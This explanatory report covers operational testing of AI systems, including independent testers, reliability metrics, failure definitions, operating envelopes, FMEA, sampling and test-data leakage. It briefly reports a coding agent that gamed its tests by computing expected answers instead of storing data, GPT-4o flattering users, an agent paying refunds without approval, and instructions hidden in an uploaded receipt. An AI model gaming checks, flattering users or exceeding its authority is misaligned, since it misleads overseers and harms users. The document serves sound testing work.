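# Operational testing of AI systems: finding their limits and correcting their failures

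## What operational testing of AI systems is

Operational testing means testing a complete system, with its users and surroundings, under the conditions of its intended use. Its results can differ widely from those of laboratory tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten written medical scenarios to three large language models (LLMs), the programs that generate a chatbot's text. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the British public who consulted the same models about the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

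Communication between users and models failed at two points. First, users often left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the user added more later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Second, users often dropped correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users had little means of telling which. The participants were acting out a scenario rather than ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. The gap may be smaller with current models, but testing the models alone couldn't show that.

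### Developmental and operational testing

The term "operational testing" comes from military procurement, which divides testing in two. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. Engineers do it throughout design, first on components, then on subsystems, then on the assembled product. Operational testing checks whether the intended users can do their job with the system in the place where they will use it. The US Air Force has traditionally kept these phases separate, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A system goes back to its designers if it fails developmental testing and moves on to operational testing if it passes. If it then fails operational testing, it returns to developmental testing.

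In operational tests, the US Defense Department assesses a system's effectiveness and suitability. GAO, the audit office of Congress, defines these terms in *Test and Evaluation* (1997). A system is operationally effective to the degree that representative users accomplish the mission with it in the planned environment. It is operationally suitable to the degree that a unit can keep it in field use, given its reliability, safety, maintainability, compatibility with other equipment and similar factors.

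Effectiveness and suitability can conflict, in civilian software too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March 2026 it lowered the default effort setting of Claude Code, its programming assistant, because long computation before an answer sometimes made the screen look frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April. The internal measurements may well have been right, but they could not show whether users would mind worse results more than longer waits.

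An operational test also needs something to compare the system with. When the US Army tested the Longbow version of its Apache helicopter, the Pentagon's test office insisted that a company flying the older version join the same exercises. According to GAO, the testers counted 300 instances of lethality for the new helicopter and 75 for the old one. Similarly, without the control group in the medical study, a reader could have mistaken 34.5% for a modest improvement over not using the system.

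### Verification and validation

Engineers outside the military make a similar distinction between verification and validation. Verification produces evidence that a product meets every written requirement. Validation produces evidence that it does what its customers and users expect in the intended environment, and involves real users where possible. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's engineering handbook, describes verification as showing whether "the product was done right" and validation as showing whether "the right product was done".

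Developmental testing is largely verification, and operational testing is one way to validate. Operational testing always concerns the complete system in use, whereas NASA's engineers validate at every level of a product, from the smallest assembly up, and may do so by analysis, demonstration or inspection as well as by test.

A product can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements omit an obvious need. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica involving an agent, an AI system in which a model carries out a task over several steps using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. A coding agent was asked to speed up a simple database, and it produced a version about six times faster that passed the tests. However, the new version no longer stored any data. The test values followed a predictable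 pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer when the test requested it.

Stoica and his colleagues find two gaps here. The first is between what people want and what they write down. No requirement stated that the database must keep whatever values users supply. The second is between the conditions testers assume and those of real use, where values don't follow the predictable pattern of the test data. Writing the missing requirement would not have been enough, because the same trick would still have passed with the same test data.

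### Why the tester is independent of the developer

Until the early 1970s each US military service largely planned, ran and reported its own operational tests, and the testers often worked under the organisations developing the weapons. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) describes how this changed. In 1971 Congress required the Defense Department to report operational test results to it, and the department told the services to assign the tests to commands independent of both the developers and the users. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which gives the Secretary of Defense and Congress its own opinion of each major system before full production. According to GAO, Congress acted after reports of conflicts of interest, inadequate tests and new systems that performed poorly in the field.

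Testing should be independent of the programme even when everyone involved is honest. In an account it admits is simplified, the National Research Council describes programme managers who win promotion by getting a system to its next milestone. They tend to see deficiencies as things to fix later, and they have a reason to hold back results that could delay or end the programme. The most troubled programmes may also have the smallest test budgets, because development absorbs the funds. The programme manager has representatives on the "scoring conference", a group of six to eight people that decides which events in a test count as failures and which to exclude.

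GAO studied 13 weapon systems and concluded that the office's oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. On the C-17 transport aircraft, the office forced a test of mass parachute drops from aircraft in close formation. The test confirmed limits on what crews could safely do, and the Army withheld its approval. GAO was hardly neutral, since it had testified in 1994 against weakening the office, and service officials told its auditors that much of the extra testing was unnecessary or beyond their means. In 1987, auditors had also found that many of the office's supposedly independent reports repeated the services' own documents word for word. To be independent, the office needed to analyse the raw data itself, but it said it lacked the staff.

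### Why learned systems strain the tradition

An AI model is a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable values to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Training automatically adjusts those values on examples until the outputs improve. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as ideal answers to users' requests. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers and adjusting the values to make high-scoring answers more likely.

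A trained model learns its behaviour from data rather than from written rules. A tester of conventional software can read in the code that a discount applies from the hundredth item, then try orders of 99 and 100 items. A trained model contains no such line to read. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that testing in AI therefore has to substitute for a missing theory, whereas aircraft engineers test designs whose behaviour a well-understood theory already constrains. A passed test thus supports conclusions about similar inputs, but researchers have no generally reliable way to determine which inputs are similar. A study that Nguyen cites found that image classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. The National Academies consider it certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data.

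Small changes in input can also change the answer. In the medical study, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Language models also usually select each word partly at random, so the same message can produce different answers on different runs. A tester who tries each case only once therefore learns little about how often the system fails on it.

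Developers also keep changing the system. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. In April 2025 it began withdrawing one of them within days of releasing it, because the model had started to flatter users and to endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the prepared evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response.

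Changes outside the model can make an AI system worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message, to make answers shorter. The company had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removed the line four days after release. A few weeks earlier, a bug in the product's ordinary code had made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The code was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept doing so on every later turn. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product, partly because it appeared only in sessions that someone resumed after an hour or more idle.

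For these reasons, an operational test examines the whole system in one exact configuration. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component has clearly failed. They add that after a change to the prompt, the model, a tool or the document collection, testers must repeat the tests the change affects, because the earlier results from those tests no longer count as evidence.

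A single operational test at the end of development cannot meet that demand. The National Academies conclude that the strict two-phase scheme fails for AI and call for testing throughout a system's life, including while it is in service. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to its annual report for 2024 takes the same position and mentions the department's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But testers who work beside developers all year find it harder to stay independent, and GAO had already listed the merging of developmental and operational testing among the trends that might strain DOT&E's oversight.

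### Why average accuracy is weak evidence of reliability

Much of the published evidence about AI systems consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, and they suit developmental testing well. Pan and colleagues hold that these scores measure capability, meaning what a system can do, rather than reliability. They define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it under stated conditions.

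Suppose that two systems each score 90%. System A always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while system B fails one time in ten, at random, on every task. If testers run each task eight times and count only the tasks that succeed every time, system A still scores 90%, but system B scores 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Users can learn which tasks not to give system A, but they can't fully rely on system B for any task. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this stricter figure, the share of tasks on which all repeated trials succeed.

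An average also gives a misspelt name and a deleted database the same weight. It ignores how the agent reached its answer, so an agent that gets the right result through an unauthorised action earns full marks. An agent that recognises its evidence is inadequate and refers the case to a person may earn none, although Pan and colleagues would count that referral as a success.

According to Nguyen, a benchmark score can still forecast performance in use, but only if the model did not train on the benchmark's questions and learned the intended concept rather than an accidental clue. Bean and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by matching questions from medical licensing examinations to their ten scenarios and comparing the three models' scores with the results of people using them. As expected, the examination score was higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons. More seriously, the two sets of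 results were largely uncorrelated, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have corrected the forecast. Replacing the human participants with simulated users helped only a little, because the simulated users did better than real people and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

### The cycle of test and repair

Under Pan and colleagues' scheme, a claim that a system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions to which the claim applies, and evidence from those conditions. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method that the US standards institute NIST released for comment in August, takes a similar approach. Evaluators begin with their objectives and build tests to suit the particular use. When a system will change in service, this work repeats in a cycle.

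1. The people responsible for the system define what counts as a failure, grade the harm that each kind can do, and state the operating envelope, which is the range of users, inputs, tools and surroundings that the system has to cope with.
2. Testers choose conditions that represent the envelope and its edges, and keep their test cases out of the developer's hands.
3. They try to make the system fail, both by hand, which practitioners call red teaming, and with automated search.
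4. They replay recorded real use through the new version to forecast how it will behave.
5. Ordinary users try the system in realistic surroundings, as in NIST's ARIA pilot, and the developer then widens access in stages.
6. Analysts work out what failure rate the results can support, given how much use the testers observed.
7. Someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back.
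8. Once it is in service, its operators record failures and trace their causes, often through a formal procedure known as FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system).
9. Developers repair the fault, which may lie in the model, its instructions, the surrounding software or the way people use it.
10. Testers check that the failure has gone and that the repair has broken nothing else, then return to whichever earlier steps the change affects.

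## Defining failures, their severity and the operating envelope

Pan and colleagues illustrate the three parts of a reliability claim (failure, envelope and evidence) with self-driving cars that four companies tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, which means that the car leaves autonomous mode. The envelope is the state's public roads during those two years. The evidence is the disengagements and mileage that California requires testers to report.

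A disengagement is not a crash and may not be dangerous, and a count of disengagements leaves out anything hazardous a car does without someone taking over. Judging whether the cars were safe requires another definition of failure, and probably other records.

### What counts as a failure

Pan and colleagues count unacceptable processes as failures, as well as the more obvious wrong results. These processes include privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. Suppose an agent may refund a shop's customers up to $200 without approval. The shop owes a customer $300, and the agent pays the full amount without asking. The customer receives the right amount, but if the agent also skips approval when it misjudges a large claim, nobody will have a chance to stop the payment. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, call a correct answer reached by an incorrect path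 a false positive.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) grades quality, suitability and efficiency separately. An auditing agent that reports the right figure but skips a required check passes on quality but fails on suitability. This use of "suitability" is narrower than the military one.

Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. This rule is harder to apply than a rule about actions, which testers can check against a log of payments and approvals. Many models write out their reasoning, but that text is weaker evidence than a log because it may justify the answer after the fact rather than show how the model reached it.

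The definition must also specify whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) state that an agent reviewing alerts about possible financial crime fails if it even attempts to contact a customer or make a regulatory filing. They call such pass-or-fail conditions "floors". If the agent misses one, the reliability claim fails, however good the agent's average performance.

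If justified refusals and referrals count as successes, the definition has to specify when they are justified. Otherwise, an agent that refers every refund request to a person would never fail. For the refund agent, a referral might count as a success when the receipt is missing or the claim exceeds $200, and as a failure when the order record is enough to decide the claim.

### Four levels of failure

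Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an AI system can fail. The refund agent could fail at each of them:

- Component failures occur in the model, its data, its document search or the supporting software. The agent misreads the date of purchase.
- Operational-loop failures occur when each step looks plausible but the sequence goes wrong. A payment request times out, the agent tries again, and the customer receives the money twice.
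- Conduct failures are actions that breach the agent's authority, or requirements such as honesty and privacy. The unapproved $300 payment is one.
- Network or governance failures lie in how several agents, or the people responsible for them, divide the work. A second agent approves refunds from the first agent's summary and never sees the receipt.

Adding a second agent as a checker may catch fewer errors than it seems. If two independent checkers each missed one error in 100, together they would miss only one in 10,000. But two copies of one model may miss nearly the same errors, so Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying miss rates without evidence that they are independent.

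One incident can involve several levels, and experts may disagree about the cause. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Pan and colleagues class this as primarily a component failure. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, blames the lack of any check of the chatbot's claims against the airline's policy. Testers can count such failures before settling the cause if they define them by what an observer would see, such as "tells a customer something that contradicts the published policy".

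### The operating envelope of a car

In automated driving, the operating envelope is called the operational design domain (ODD). The standard definition covers the conditions engineers designed the system for, including geography, weather, time of day, and road and traffic features. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies this definition to AI testing.

These domains vary greatly in breadth. In May 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles listed WeRide's approved domain as San Jose and Santa Clara, in daytime, at up to 50 mph, in weather no worse than light rain or similar. Waymo (2026) states a much broader domain that covers every type of road that ride-hailing and delivery services can reach, all speed limits, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely.

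A developer who claims a broader operating envelope is claiming that the system works in more conditions, and needs more evidence to support that claim. Under rules the California DMV has adopted, makers of most autonomous vehicles who apply to deploy them must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain".

The California DMV's (2025) proposed rules also required makers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the stated domain. If snow is outside that domain, driving in it is itself a failure, and the maker cannot dismiss a crash there on the grounds that the car should not have been there. Terms such as "light" rain and "widespread" snow then need measurable limits, because both the car and the tester have to recognise the boundary.

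### The operating envelope of a software agent

Roads and weather mean little for a software agent, whose envelope depends mainly on what it may do. Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft for banks, describe an envelope in four parts. One of their examples is an agent that deals with problem payments:

- Autonomy: a person approves every material action.
- Domain: the agent works only on payment exceptions.
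- Actions: it may read records, analyse them, draft text and write internal notes. It may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank.
- Controls: separate software blocks any attempt to move money and logs it.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record has no side effects, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a completed transfer is irreversible. Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads records is less risky than an assistant that prepares a transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data makes the read-only agent riskier. Several agents may also jointly carry out a task that none of them is allowed to complete alone, for example if one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The operating envelope for the whole system has to cover such combinations.

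Each part of the description can be false. The statement about actions is false if the agent's credentials would let it move money, even if it never has. The statement about controls is false if a documented safeguard is missing from the running system, and the statement about the domain is false if the agent carries on with a task outside it. The statement about autonomy is false if reviewers approve everything by reflex, which approval logs may show. Hsu and colleagues would then class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Testers can check for reflexive approval by inserting wrong but harmless proposals, using software to block them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

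The same document grades the evidence. At the lowest level, the bank has only compiled its own documents and settings. At the next level, the bank has tested the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor has run the tests. The overall grade is the lowest level reached by any of the four parts. In the draft's worked examples, the claim lapses after a month or on any material change, whichever comes first. The scheme is still a proposal, and the document does not yet show that two banks would describe the same agent in the same words.

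### Grading severity

Testers grade a failure's severity, meaning the harm it does, separately from how often it happens. Boston and colleagues adapt four grades from a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and attach a response to each. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process, so automated work stops. A critical failure produces materially wrong results, which a person must review before anyone relies on them. A marginal failure degrades the results but leaves them usable, so staff periodically check a sample. A negligible failure needs no human attention. Linking grades to responses makes grading easier, because whether to stop the system is a clearer question than how bad the failure is.

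Boston and colleagues tried the grades on 220 runs of an early-stage auditing system with synthetic documents. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number needing human investigation 43-fold. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted accounting errors from clean ones. The findings reflected faults in how the system's parts worked together, and these faults hid the accounting errors.

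Bajaj also grades how widely the harm spreads, from a single request to the general public, and how soon anyone notices. Of 36 verifiable public incidents, 53% were silent, meaning that they were discovered only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The share among all failures may well be lower, since failures that an alarm catches within minutes seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

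### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing failures before they happen and deciding which to tackle first. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out its usual steps:

1. List the system's functions. The refund agent checks a claim, calculates the amount, obtains approval if necessary and pays.
2. List the ways in which each function can fail.
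3. Find the possible causes of each failure mode.
4. Trace its effects, both on the next step and on the system as a whole.
5. Score its severity, its occurrence (how often it happens) and its detection (how hard it is to notice), commonly from 1 to 10. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
6. Choose actions to prevent the failure or limit its effects.

With illustrative scores, part of the analysis for the refund agent might look like this:

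| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a valid refund | Superseded policy document | Customer loses money and may not complain | 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 | Remove old policies; review a sample of refusals |
| Refunds $20 too much | Model overlooks a discount | Small loss | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | Ordinary software calculates the amount |
| Pays $50,000 to a fraudster | Instructions hidden in an uploaded receipt | Severe loss | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 | Payment cap that the agent cannot change |
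| Pays a correct $300 without approval | Limit appears only in the agent's instructions | Nobody checks large refunds | 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 | Payment software enforces the limit |

The analysis is useful even if nobody trusts the scores, because it connects each failure to a cause and an action. It also draws attention to wrongful refusals, which are easy to miss. But the risk priority number ranks a $50,000 fraud below a $20 overpayment. The scores only show order, yet multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, when the larger loss is 2,500 times the smaller.

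The scores are also subjective. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several attempts to make them more consistent. It finds that language models can suggest failure modes, causes and effects, but they score them inconsistently and a person needs to check the results.

Some versions of the method drop the detection score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an extension that ranks failures by criticality, usually a function of severity and probability. Boston and colleagues replace detection with the breadth and duration of the harm. Neither change solves the problem if analysts still multiply ranks. A simpler safeguard is to require action on any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ranks.

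Where testers can estimate probabilities and losses, they can use Pan and colleagues' definition of risk, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its expected severity when it occurs. A $20 error once in 1,000 tasks costs an average of $0.02 per task. A $50,000 error once in 100,000 tasks costs an average of $0.50, or 25 times as much, so this measure correctly ranks it higher. The ranking would hold even if the estimated frequency of the $50,000 error were ten times too high, because an error of that size once in a million tasks would still cost $0.05 per task.

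Most agent failures are harmless and a few are disastrous, so if this calculation uses an average from a small test, it will probably miss the cases that matter most. A later section covers how much testing these rare failures require. Some harms, such as a breach of medical privacy, also have no agreed price, so a minimum standard suits them better than an average.

### Signs of a bad definition

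Graders who apply a good definition to the same log should usually reach the same answer. When they don't, the disputed cases often reveal a missing rule, such as whether a correct refund that arrives a week late is a failure. Some disagreement will remain because, as Boston and colleagues point out, deciding whether many agents' outputs are correct takes professional judgement. Testers should report that disagreement rather than only the majority vote.

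The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. For example, the requirement "The agent treats customers fairly" is untestable until someone specifies which records would show unfair treatment. A precise definition can still be too narrow, as were the requirements that let a coding agent deliver a database that stored nothing.

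A definition is also bad if it lets someone with an interest in the result exclude real failures. People who leave out symptoms are ordinary users and belong in the envelope, but in the medical chatbot study a developer could have blamed them and excluded their conversations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers specify the mission and the limits on the agent's behaviour before any test begins. Testers should also set the rules for excluding events at that point, and later report the failure count with and without the exclusions.

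A definition of failure is most misleading when it gives a count of zero only because nothing in the system could register the failure. Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where every measurement looks normal while the system is failing. If the shop counts wrongful refusals only through complaints, it misses customers who give up without complaining. Testers can check for this by planting a few known wrongful refusals in the records and seeing whether the count rises.

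## Choosing test conditions and keeping test data independent

An operating envelope usually contains far more situations than anyone can test. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) write in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of a US defence guidebook, that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers instead run a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Whether those conclusions are sound depends on how the sample relates to real use and whether the developer has already used the same cases to build or tune the system.

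The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) advises testers to check early that a viable test programme can support each requirement, not only that the requirement is testable in principle. For example, a requirement that a car cope with all rain is testable in principle, but a test programme run during a dry summer could not support it.

### Sampling by frequency of use

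An operational profile lists the conditions in which people use a system and the share of use under each. If testers draw cases at random in those proportions, the failure rate in the test is a fair estimate of the failure rate in actual use.

The shares can come from logs of an earlier version or, for a new system, from records of the work it will take over. A shop could estimate the profile for its refund agent from the claims its staff handled last year. That profile will be somewhat wrong, because people write differently to a chatbot than to a clerk, and customers who hear that the agent pays quickly may submit weaker claims. Testers should estimate the profile again once the system is in service.

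The shares also depend on the unit used to measure exposure. A car that drives 2% of its miles in rain at night may spend 3% of its hours there, because it drives more slowly in those conditions.

### Testing the edges and reweighting the results

Sampling in proportion to use leaves few tests for rare conditions, which may cause most of the failures. Suppose that a self-driving car fails on 10% of trips in night rain and on 0.1% of all other trips:

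| Condition | Share of trips | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | 2% | 10% | 0.200% |
| Everything else | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| All trips | 100% | | 0.298% |

Night rain causes two-thirds of the failures, but a proportional test of 1,000 trips includes only about 20 in night rain. If each of those trips has a 10% chance of failure, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 succeed.

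In stratified sampling, testers divide the envelope into conditions, called strata, and decide how many tests to run in each. If they run 500 trips in night rain and 500 elsewhere, they can expect about 50 failures in night rain, enough to study the causes. To estimate the overall failure rate, they have to reweight the results by multiplying each stratum's failure rate by its share of real use and adding the products: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%. Dividing all the failures by all the trips would give 5.05%, about 17 times the true rate, because the test contains 25 times as much night rain as real use does.

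Testing the edges more heavily can also make the overall estimate more precise. Under the best allocation, the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate p. In this example, night rain should get about 16% of the tests, eight times its share of use. Over 1,000 trips, this gives a standard error (roughly, the typical error of the estimate) of about 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for proportional sampling and 0.14 for the equal split. A small pilot test can supply the rough estimates of failure rates needed to calculate the allocation.

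Stratified results remain useful when the profile changes. If the company moves to a city where night rain makes up 4% of trips, it can update the forecast to 0.496% without any new driving, as long as the roads and rain are similar.

Reweighting can't correct a biased sample within a stratum. If the testers chose the darkest roads and the heaviest storms, the 10% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary night rain. Reweighting also can't supply results for a stratum that nobody tested. Cases that testers pick because they expect the system to fail, as red teams do, don't belong in the calculation because their share of actual use is unknown.

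Some edge cases lie just outside the envelope. A tester might send the refund agent claims of $199, $200 and $201 to see whether it asks for approval only above its limit, or drive a car towards snow to see whether it stops in time. Where such conditions are too rare or dangerous to arrange, testers can simulate them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for simulating "infrequent and dangerous conditions".

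### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the shop describes each refund claim by ten factors, such as the amount, the customer's language and the state of the receipt, and gives each factor four values. A receipt, for example, may be clear, blurred, missing or altered. This gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors rather than of all ten. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 in total. Since one test case sets all ten factors, it covers 45 of the 720 at once, and software can find a few dozen cases that together cover them all. A smaller example shows how this works. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all 12 pairs of values:

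| Test | Light | Surface | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Straight |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Bend |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Bend |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Straight |

No test has a wet bend at night, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three conditions. Covering every triple of values would catch it but would need more tests. Ten factors with four values each give 7,680 triples, which take at least 64 tests to cover and in practice usually more than 100.

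The case for stopping at pairs or triples of conditions rests on studies of past software failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, one or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70% and 97% of the failures, and three or fewer triggered between 89% and 99%. No failure needed more than six. Testing every pair or triple would find at most these percentages of failures, because testers must also choose the right values for each factor and notice the failure when it happens.

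The Department of Defense lists combinatorial testing among its test methods and describes it as "pseudo-exhaustive". That description overstates how thoroughly the method tests learned models, because the evidence comes from conventional software. A written rule treats every missing receipt alike, so testing it on one case reveals a lot about other cases. A model may respond differently to two customers who both say they have lost a receipt, just as the chatbots did to two similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. Testers therefore need several different cases for each pair and several runs of each case.

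The method also covers only the factors that someone thought to list. Someone testing the image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass might have varied the breed, distance and light, but not the background. A covering set also includes rare pairs about as often as common ones, so the share of its tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

Counting combinations is still a good way to find gaps in a data set. One of the manual's suggested measures of test adequacy compares the combinations of features in the test data with those in the operational environment. If the shop's test set contains Spanish messages and altered receipts but never both together, it offers no direct evidence about Spanish-speaking customers with altered receipts. Another suggested measure is the similarity between the test data and the training data. A test set that closely resembles the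 training data may cover the envelope well but provide little evidence about new cases.

### The four data sets in the US defence manual

A developer who has seen the test cases can, even without meaning to, build a system that handles those cases and little else. The Department of Defense guards against this by distinguishing four sets of data:

| Data set | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model its task | The developer; testers may inspect it but not use it to judge operational performance |
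| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and tune the settings that control training | The developer; testers may inspect it |
| Test | Measure the capabilities and limits of the finished model | Both the developer and the testers |
| Independent test | Judge operational performance on cases new to the model | The testers only |

"Validation" here has a narrower meaning than it does in engineering.

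A shared test set lets the developer and the testers run the same cases and settle any disagreement about the score. The independent set shows whether the result extends to other cases. It must contain no case from the other three sets, represent operational use, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It includes conditions like those in the training data as well as new ones. The new conditions make the independent set harder, so a lower score on it doesn't prove that the developer overfitted the model to the shared set. Testers can make a fairer comparison by scoring the familiar conditions separately.

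The independent set may include both real and synthetic data, but Jordan and Sparrow caution that synthetic data can cause problems as well as solve them. For example, if the same simulator generates the training data and the withheld test data, the test cases may all be new but contain the same simulator mistakes as the training data. A car could learn to recognise simulated rain and pass the test without being able to recognise real rain.

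The military's operational testers hold the independent test set in reserve, jointly with a "trusted agent" whom the programme appoints to help develop and maintain the test data. The programme manager must give the testers the developer's training data, but the testers do not hand over the independent set in return. They can therefore check whether the two overlap without revealing their own cases.

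The independent set should also grow to cover more of the operational space, and the test plan should set out how. The shop could add a random sample of each month's new claims, with the correct decisions checked by staff. If it added only claims the agent had got wrong, the set would become less representative of ordinary use and unfairly hard on the version that made those errors. Growth also makes scores from different dates hard to compare, so testers should number each edition and keep part of the set unchanged. If they show the developer a withheld case, for instance to help with a repair, they need to replace it.

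As issued in December 2024, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It also does not bind civilian developers. Separating test data from training data makes just as much sense for language models but is harder, because developers train these models on much of the public internet and often won't let outsiders search the training data.

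### How test data leak

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers, so that the score overstates performance on new cases. In the simplest case, a published benchmark ends up in the training data. Barring any case from appearing in both the training and test sets prevents this, but near copies can still leak. If a developer splits the frames of a driving video at random, one frame may go into the training set and the next, almost identical, into the test set. Testers should keep all the frames from one drive in the same set, and do the same with all the records of one patient or customer.

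Agents can also find answers during the test, for example if their search tool reaches a web page with the solutions. When testers send withheld cases to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions. The testers therefore need either an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions or train on them, or a copy of the model to run themselves. Scores also reveal a little about the test, since a developer who keeps whichever version scores best gradually fits the system to it.

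Several signs suggest leakage:

- The model does much better on published questions than on new ones of similar difficulty.
- Its score drops when testers change names, numbers or wording that should not affect the answer.
- It can complete a test question word for word from the first few words.
- It gives the official answer even where the answer key is wrong.
- It answers correctly when testers remove the document or image that the question depends on.

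Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models score higher on published questions than on new ones. They wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions tended to drop further. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Leakage can therefore inflate a score without accounting for most of it, so testers have to measure its effect rather than assume that a leaked benchmark is worthless.

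An audit for leakage might proceed as follows:

1. Record where each test case came from, when anyone published it and who has had access to it.
2. Search the training data for exact copies, then for near copies and for cases from the same source. If the developer won't open the data, ask a third party to run the search.
3. Write new versions of a random sample of the test cases, have experts check that they are equally hard, and compare the scores.
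4. Remove the suspect cases, score the system again and report both results.

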